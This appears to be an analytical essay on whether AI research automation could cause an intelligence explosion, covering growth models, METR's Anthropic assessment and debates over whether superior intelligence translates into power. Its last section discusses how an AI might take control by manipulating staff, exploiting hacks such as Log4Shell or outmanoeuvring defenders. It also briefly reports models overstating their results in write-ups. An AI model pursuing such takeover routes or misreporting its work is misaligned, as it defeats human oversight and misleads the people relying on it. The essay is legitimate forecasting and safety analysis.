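METR traced where the ideas came from and found that most of the first 20 records copied or adapted methods that researchers had already developed elsewhere. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods made it 3.0 times faster, and new inventions made it 1.6 times faster. One early invention, a training method called Muon, was later used to train large commercial models. After the first 20 records, a third came from new inventions. The early slope therefore reflects a one-off gain as contestants caught up with the rest of the field.

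Returns can also be measured in money. In a follow-up in July, METR (2026) estimated how much human work each record took. Making training 1% faster cost roughly $200 in labour before about record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The $200 figure is much too low because METR did not count the earlier work of the researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed, so the comparison overstates the fall in returns. More surprisingly, METR found that the cost then stayed level while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Halving the time takes about 69 gains of 1%, or some $170,000 at that rate.

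This result is weak evidence against the idea that returns must keep falling. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 24 hours on each of six records. For the other records, METR asked a language model to guess the hours from the code, and its guesses matched the contributors' figures poorly. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming harder to find, but that better tools and experience made up for it. METR doubts that the effort needed for each record would stay level over a wider range.

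Both descriptions fit the past records reasonably well, but they imply very different amounts of remaining room for improvement. Future records could show which is right. From record 19 to record 82, the time fell by 57%, or about 1.3% per record. If that rate continues, the next halving will take around 50 more records. If the times instead follow the line with a slope of −0.53, it will take about 220 more records.

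A period of little progress is weak evidence that no further improvement is possible. The record time in the NanoGPT speedrun stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had already applied many improvements. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how it then fell to two minutes and 20 seconds.

A curve can also flatten because whoever is searching fails to find the improvements that remain. METR let AI agents work on record 78 with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements, and the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. In a related contest to reach the target in the fewest training steps, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that agents had reached 2,930 steps in May, slightly better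 than a human baseline of 2,990. The human record later fell to 2,600, so the agents' results in May reflected their own limits more than how much improvement was left.

Nobody can calculate the shortest possible training time, so it is unknown how much room for improvement the speedrun has left. The speedrun also uses a small model, with 124 million weights. Some tricks that help a model of that size do nothing for one a thousand times larger, and some of the most valuable ideas in AI have helped only at large scale. Researchers could run out of ideas for improving the speedrun while still having plenty for large-scale training, or the reverse.

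### What a good measure would need

Measuring the remaining room for improvement requires knowing the best possible performance, or at least a proven bound on it. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of places. Mathematicians can prove that every route must be at least a certain length, even if they haven't found the shortest one. Keld Helsgaun's best route through 1.9 million places around the world is within 0.05% of this bound, so no AI system, however intelligent, could shorten it by more than 0.05%. Weather forecasting also has an approximate limit, because small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is no longer useful.

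The tasks should also have results that matter outside the test, but testing on such tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if anyone could be found to do it. Long tasks in real workplaces also have shifting goals, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. A plan to gain power would depend on tasks like these, and for most of them nobody can say what perfect performance would be.

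Finally, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards can make progress across the same models appear to slow down or speed up. Natural units help, such as dollars saved, days of accurate forecast or big blinds lost per hand. Where none exists, a sceptic and an optimist could agree today on a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, and write down how large a gain each expects by 2028.

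## Whether AI that does AI research can outrun harder problems

Large headroom would let AI improve for a long time, but it would not make the improvement fast. If AI systems do the research, better AI means more and better researchers, which speeds up progress. But developers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work, which slows progress. Economists have a standard model of how these two effects combine, and much of the dispute about an intelligence explosion is over the value of one number in it.

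### The growth model and its threshold

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from a unit of compute, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, starts from the usual formula:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the units.
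- λ (lambda) describes how well extra effort adds up. It is at most 1, and lower if researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 52%.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort increases.

R depends on hiring while people do the research, but if AI does all of it, R is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

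Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, raising it by about 7%. If β is 0.8, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.2), lowering it by about 13%. Progress speeds up whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. If r is below 1, each round of progress provides less labour than the next round needs.

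The table shows what happens on a fixed stock of chips if λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year:

| β | r | Change in growth rate per doubling of A | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | +23% | About 2 months | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | About 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | None | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −13% | 3.5 years | 20 years |

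An r just above 1 gives an explosion in the mathematical sense. At 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years, though real software would hit its limits first. For the first few years, growth at an r of 1.2 would be hard to tell from steady growth. Even with an r of 0.75, software would become a thousand times more efficient in 20 years.

In the model, if AI suddenly gave a laboratory ten times as much research effort, the growth rate would immediately rise about fourfold, whatever the value of β. Only r determines whether the speed-up then builds on itself or fades.

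### What harder ideas imply

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Chipmakers doubled the density of their chips about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Thorstad relies on such evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and adds that bottlenecks and physical limits would also hold back a self-improving system.

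The chip figures show that research became less productive, but they also imply an r far above the threshold. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r was about 5. If chips had been able to do the research that improved them, progress would have accelerated. For the US economy as a whole, the same paper's estimates imply an r of only about 0.3. If ideas are getting harder to find, β is above zero, but the sceptic's argument requires β to be above λ, and whether it is varies by field.

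The computer scientist Ed Felten made a stronger argument in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose only linearly. Felten suggested that designing better machines may be like chess. If a machine's design skill grows with the logarithm of its intelligence, then its intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly. A machine whose intelligence rose from 10 to 10,000 would then be improving only four times as fast as before, and its percentage growth rate would have fallen by a factor of 250.

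But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a lead of 400 points to odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later estimated an r of 0.83 for chess software. This is below the threshold, which gives sceptics some support, but Felten's formula would imply an r that falls towards zero.

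### Experiments that need chips

AI researchers need compute to think, and they also need compute to test their ideas. Better software supplies more AI labour, but it does not supply more chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily labour can replace experiments. If the two are equally important, research effort is

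R = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Starting from one unit of each, and holding compute fixed, the formula gives:

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double research effort. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from AI laboratories' spending. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on whether they assumed useful experiments have to be near the scale of the largest models. If small experiments are enough, researchers can run more of them as software improves, but otherwise the number of chips limits progress.

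Even a moderate value of σ makes an explosion harder. If σ is 1, doubling AI labour multiplies effort by only √2. This halves the effective λ, so λ/β would have to exceed 2 for progress to speed up. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is only 1.2.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is more pessimistic, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. That corresponds to an r of about 0.1 to 0.2. Naam argues that heavy use of AI brings sharply diminishing gains in research, and that laboratories have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their pace. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing. Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

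### Measured values of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times more efficient each year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an estimate of 1.07 for r.

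Other estimates come from Epoch AI and Forethought. At Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill followed the work of Erdil and colleagues. At Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared several fields, and Davidson and Tom Houlden used data from computer vision (software that interprets images).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
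| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. The estimates also cover a period when people did the research and compute for experiments grew quickly. Tadepalli's ratio counts staff as the only research input, so it attributes to staff any progress that came from having more chips.

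As a rough calculation, suppose that compute for experiments has grown fivefold a year, as training compute has, and matters as much as staff. The combined input would then have grown about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and r would be about 0.75. If the stock of chips stayed fixed during an explosion, only the labour half of that input could grow, so the effective return would be about 0.37. That is two to four times higher than Naam's estimate implies, but well below the threshold. The role of experiments could therefore matter more than the differences between the published values of r.

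### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Another weakness of the standard formula is its assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Running more copies of an AI does not help with a task that none of them can do.

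Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into efficiency, the amount of research AI gets done per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

If efficiency improves but the share of tasks that AI can do stays the same, the tasks left to people limit research output. Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the human research staff, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If people have to do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold. If they have to do a tenth, the ceiling is about 370-fold.

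If only capability improves, the number of AI researchers the laboratory's chips can run does not grow. The laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks, so ideas eventually get harder to find faster than it gets better at finding them.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that AI could not yet do. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to training compute, which could not increase during an explosion with a fixed supply of chips. This gives a return of 3.45 for capability, far above the threshold, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

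Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37%, only efficiency was too slow, and in 7% only capability was. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the slowest fifth. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

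The high value for capability is uncertain because the calculation assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The models that METR tested in 2026 judged arguments poorly and designed evaluations that METR's researchers considered useless. If some short tasks need judgment that AI lacks, people would remain a bottleneck for longer than the time horizon suggests.

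### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

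METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

The published part of the evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

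Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks, the two things most relevant to r. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or steep diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but readers have to take this on trust.

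METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to say that the company had removed evidence. Bot Mutiny also reports reasons not to be fully confident. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through.

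METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The growth model's threshold applies to a laboratory where AI does all the research. Anthropic had not reached that stage, so its speed-up mostly reflects how much labour AI has added, and only indirectly indicates what r would be once AI does all the research.

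Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

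### How much labour a doubling takes

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the material that Anthropic removed.

Capability comes from software and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the acceleration, so it must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research needs labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not increase, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

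These figures partly support the sceptics. If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, returns to labour diminish steeply, as Naam argues. AI can still accelerate progress if the supply of labour grows fast enough to make up for this.

If AI doubled the pace of software progress, its boost to research labour would have to keep growing to hold that pace. Laboratory staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, which was enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas at the old rate of progress. In the growth model, progress that is twice as fast requires research effort to grow by 2.4 squared, or nearly sixfold a year. If staff keep growing at the same rate, AI's multiplying effect on their labour also has to grow 2.4-fold a year. If AI kept making each researcher ten times as productive, but no more than that, progress would gradually slow down again.

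Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest that the multiplier has grown faster than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By November, according to Cotra, informal reports put the figure at about twelve. But people judge their own productivity poorly, and Anthropic expected the true figure in March to be somewhat lower than four. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions, and noted that it had found such answers hard to calibrate in its own research.

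Anthropic's other figures have similar problems. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a test where Claude tries to speed up the training of a small model, the average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the test has a fixed goal and a program that measures success, and AI does best under those conditions.

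### A late gain from reinforcement learning

METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. When OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, nostalgebraist notes, nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's doubling is weak evidence about r. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined fits this explanation, since a company that catches up with its competitors accelerates more than the field does. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

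Mowshowitz replies that public models are only part of the evidence. Their scores alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models lie above that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This weakens the case for a single jump, but RL could still have caused a lasting change in slope. METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI after seeing internal data that could help separate AI's effect from RL's. Readers who trust METR's judgment have good reason to reject nostalgebraist's explanation, but the published scores alone do not justify rejecting it.

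### What Google and OpenAI found

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's article that month, "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation.

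AI may still have contributed to the steady rate of progress, because if ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without some new source of labour. But the finding does show that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without any visible acceleration. Google's message has since become less clear. In November, The News International reported in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

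OpenAI's data suggest that more AI labour may bring little acceleration if the number of experiments does not keep pace. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, discusses figures that the company published in November. Researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen with it, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speed-up.

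One would expect this levelling off if chips limit the number of experiments. AI can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but a laboratory can run only as many as its compute allows. The number could also have levelled off because each experiment has become larger. A count of experiments does not measure how well researchers chose them.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

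If AI chose better experiments, a laboratory could learn more from the same chips, which would ease the compute bottleneck. *TasteVal*, published by Jaffe and Sherburn in October 2026, measured this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent programmed and ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the AI with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as these best attempts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

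If that advantage carried over to research at a laboratory, it would be worth as much as 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. A doubling time of three months is also far shorter than the time it takes to build data centres. But eight tasks are a small sample, and choices that work in small experiments may not work in a model that takes months to train.

Anthropic found a similar trend in its researchers' own work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's choice or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made mistakes,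 these figures do not mean that Claude has better judgment than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on one Claude model judging another.

AI did much worse when Epoch AI tested whether it could invent something. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though the method was not new to them.

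Both results can be correct, because choosing among experiments for a given question is easier than thinking of a new method. How they affect r depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could take over most of the work before it becomes inventive. But if incremental gains run out without new methods to build on, invention would become the bottleneck that Tadepalli's model describes, and faster routine work would only make that happen sooner.

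Anthropic has one example of AI carrying out a whole research project. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But Anthropic's staff had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

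### Forecasts after METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. It focuses on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had previously given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

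Their estimate is that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of at least this size by November a chance of less than 4%. They then tried several ways of forecasting from the new figure:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgment in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
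| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolations assume that the recent pace will continue, but it may not if part of it came from a one-off gain. They do not assume that the feedback loop gets stronger, so they do not require r to be above 1. Because they share some evidence, their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent forecasts would be.

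The February forecast is the most fragile. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the observed speed-up, and in those few, unusual runs AI improves research especially quickly. If METR's estimate is too high, or RL caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks, they selected the wrong runs. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

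Tom Davidson, who produced two of the estimates of r above, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

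Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, doubling the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, in which extra labour makes almost no difference. A bottleneck could still appear later, when AI labour is even more abundant. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, so researchers could not discover or use them without larger training runs. His view of the third stage has changed only a little, because the same amount of effort has not become much more productive if AI labour caused most of the acceleration.

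He concludes that an explosion "could go either way". The evidence so far could hardly settle the question. If r were 1.2, as in the growth model's second case, and software became three times as efficient each year, full automation would raise the growth rate by only about 12% in its first year. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speed-up, 1.3 to 3, is far too wide to show a change that small. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop never became strong enough to keep accelerating it.

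## Arguments about how much power extra intelligence gives

To take control, an AI system that improved very quickly would still have to turn its capability into power over people who have armies, money and access to the off switch. According to several arguments, it could not, because power levels off while capability keeps rising. These arguments don't assume that AI progress will slow down, so the fast progress of 2026 does not refute them.

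### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Hanania thinks that extra intelligence helps little with most problems. Almost anyone can understand what 5 × 5 means, and a genius understands it no better. Bringing democracy to China is so hard that someone with an IQ of 160 might have no better plan than someone with an IQ of 120. Hanania suggests that people overrate intelligence because they focus on the narrow band of tasks that some people can do and others cannot, such as making a discovery in theoretical physics.

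Hanania argues that overthrowing the Chinese Communist Party would be too hard for any AI. A chess program can prepare by playing a vast number of real games against itself, but an AI that simulated politics would be practising on a model that may be wrong. He argues that the AI could test this model properly only if it already controlled the world. He also doubts that a good model is possible, because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form 3 pairs, six form 15, and a thousand would form 499,500.

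The AI could instead outwit its opponents one step at a time, without a master plan. Hanania replies that the steps get harder. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers may be unable to take over a state, and one that can take over a state may be unable to take over the world. Delay also gives people time to adjust and to build other AI systems that oppose the first one. An AI that understood this might settle for making its owner's business more efficient.

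Some politicians have gained great power by judging particular people and situations better than their rivals did, though none has ever had an accurate model of a whole society. Being unable to simulate a society therefore wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from gaining power in the same way. An AI could also test its ideas without controlling the world, as advertisers do when they try two messages on small groups and compare the results.

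Another objection, from a reader's comment on Hanania's essay, is that an AI might not need to manipulate anyone if its scientific discoveries let it overpower people by force. Intelligence clearly helps in science and engineering, so Hanania's argument is stronger against a takeover through politics than against one through technology. His point about delay applies to both, although delay could also help an AI if people came to depend on it in the meantime.

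The political blogger Curtis Yarvin, in *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, puts more weight on missing information. He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's example of trying to work out the length of the Emperor of China's nose when nobody has ever seen it. A brilliant AI could make a good guess from DNA and portraits of the emperor's relatives, but a doctor with calipers would do better. Yarvin thinks persuasion is similarly limited by the psychology of the person receiving the message. For example, a system administrator acts only on messages that seem normal and come from a trusted source, however clever those messages are.

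These examples hold the AI's information and access fixed, but an AI could use its intelligence to get more of both, for instance by hacking in to read the doctor's notes or write from the boss's account. Yarvin dismisses such hacking as fantasy. One of his readers replied by citing Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. It had been on millions of machines for years. Everything needed to find it was in public code, but hardly anyone had looked in the right way.

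Yarvin also claims that a mind smarter than a very smart human would find few additional patterns. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict this, at least for mathematics, where solving a problem doesn't depend on hidden facts. His argument is more convincing for secret plans, private loyalties and other facts that an AI would have to go out and discover.

### Why the most intelligent people are not in charge

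If intelligence brought power, one would expect the most intelligent people to run companies and countries. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, use Swedish data to argue that they do not. The Swedish army tested the cognitive skills of young men, and researchers later compared the scores of men in different occupations:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
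|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

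However, these averages do not show that returns to intelligence diminish. Suppose that suitability for running a large company correlates with intelligence at 0.25, and that boards choose the most suitable 0.1% of people. The people chosen would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability but only 0.85 (0.25 × 3.4) in intelligence, which is the Swedish figure for large companies. Yet in this example each extra standard deviation of intelligence adds the same amount of suitability, however intelligent the person already is.

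The data therefore suggest that intelligence is one of several things a leader needs, and perhaps not the most important. But chief executives of larger companies tend to have higher scores, which is some evidence that intelligence still helps near the top. The data cannot show how much it would help far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman's second argument is about how far ahead anyone can plan. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company cannot tell whether its ten-year strategy worked until ten years have passed. Over such periods, as in weather forecasting, small errors grow until a sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, so greater precision brings steeply diminishing returns. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for only two more days, and cutting it to a thousandth adds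 only about 20.

Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have a large advantage over people in short-term work, such as engineering, and a small one in long-term strategy. This matters for takeover because people will have AI too. A hostile system that planned for the long term would face people who used short-term AI to write secure software, look for intrusions and check the hostile system's work. Barak and Edelman think the system's better planning would not make up for these defenses.

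One answer is that a strategist does not have to predict far ahead. A driver cannot foresee the traffic an hour from now but can steer around each car as it appears. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." If an AI reacted faster and slightly better than its rivals at each step, it could beat them without a plan too complex for people to follow.

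A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also pointed out that science has long-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. Highly intelligent people dominate mathematics, so a distant goal does not by itself make intelligence useless. The number of other people whose behaviour a plan depends on may matter more.

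Barak and Edelman also expected reinforcement learning to work poorly on long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps but only a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000, so on the longer task the model almost never receives a reward to learn from. At the time, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to train models to complete programming tasks that take people many hours. Those tasks are still far shorter than a political campaign lasting years, which no developer could run thousands of times to train a model.

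### Why evolution stopped where it did

Another argument is based on human evolution. People dominate other animals largely because of their intelligence, so natural selection should have kept increasing it as long as more of it was useful. Because human intelligence stopped at its present level, the argument goes, more of it must bring little benefit.

But natural selection stops favouring greater intelligence once the drawbacks of a further increase outweigh the benefits, and this can happen while the benefits are still large. The human brain already uses 15% to 20% of the body's energy. A larger one would need more food, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A clever person also bears all the drawbacks of a large brain, while the neighbours share the benefits of that person's inventions.

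AI systems do not have these constraints. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Machines also have costs, such as chips and electricity, but there is no evidence that these costs start to exceed the benefits at human-level intelligence.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that life on the African savanna put no particular evolutionary pressure on people to make the best possible forecasts, so there is little reason to think that they do (quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025).

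The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that people became powerful mainly by mastering tools, not through their biology, and that they can master AI as well. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton surpassed Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more knowledge, not because he was more intelligent. If they are right, individual intelligence has not been the main limit on human achievement for a long time.

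This weakens the comparison between people and apes, but AI can build on human knowledge too. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears roughly two million tokens a year. Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on ten trillion tokens, which would take a person five million years to read or hear at that rate.

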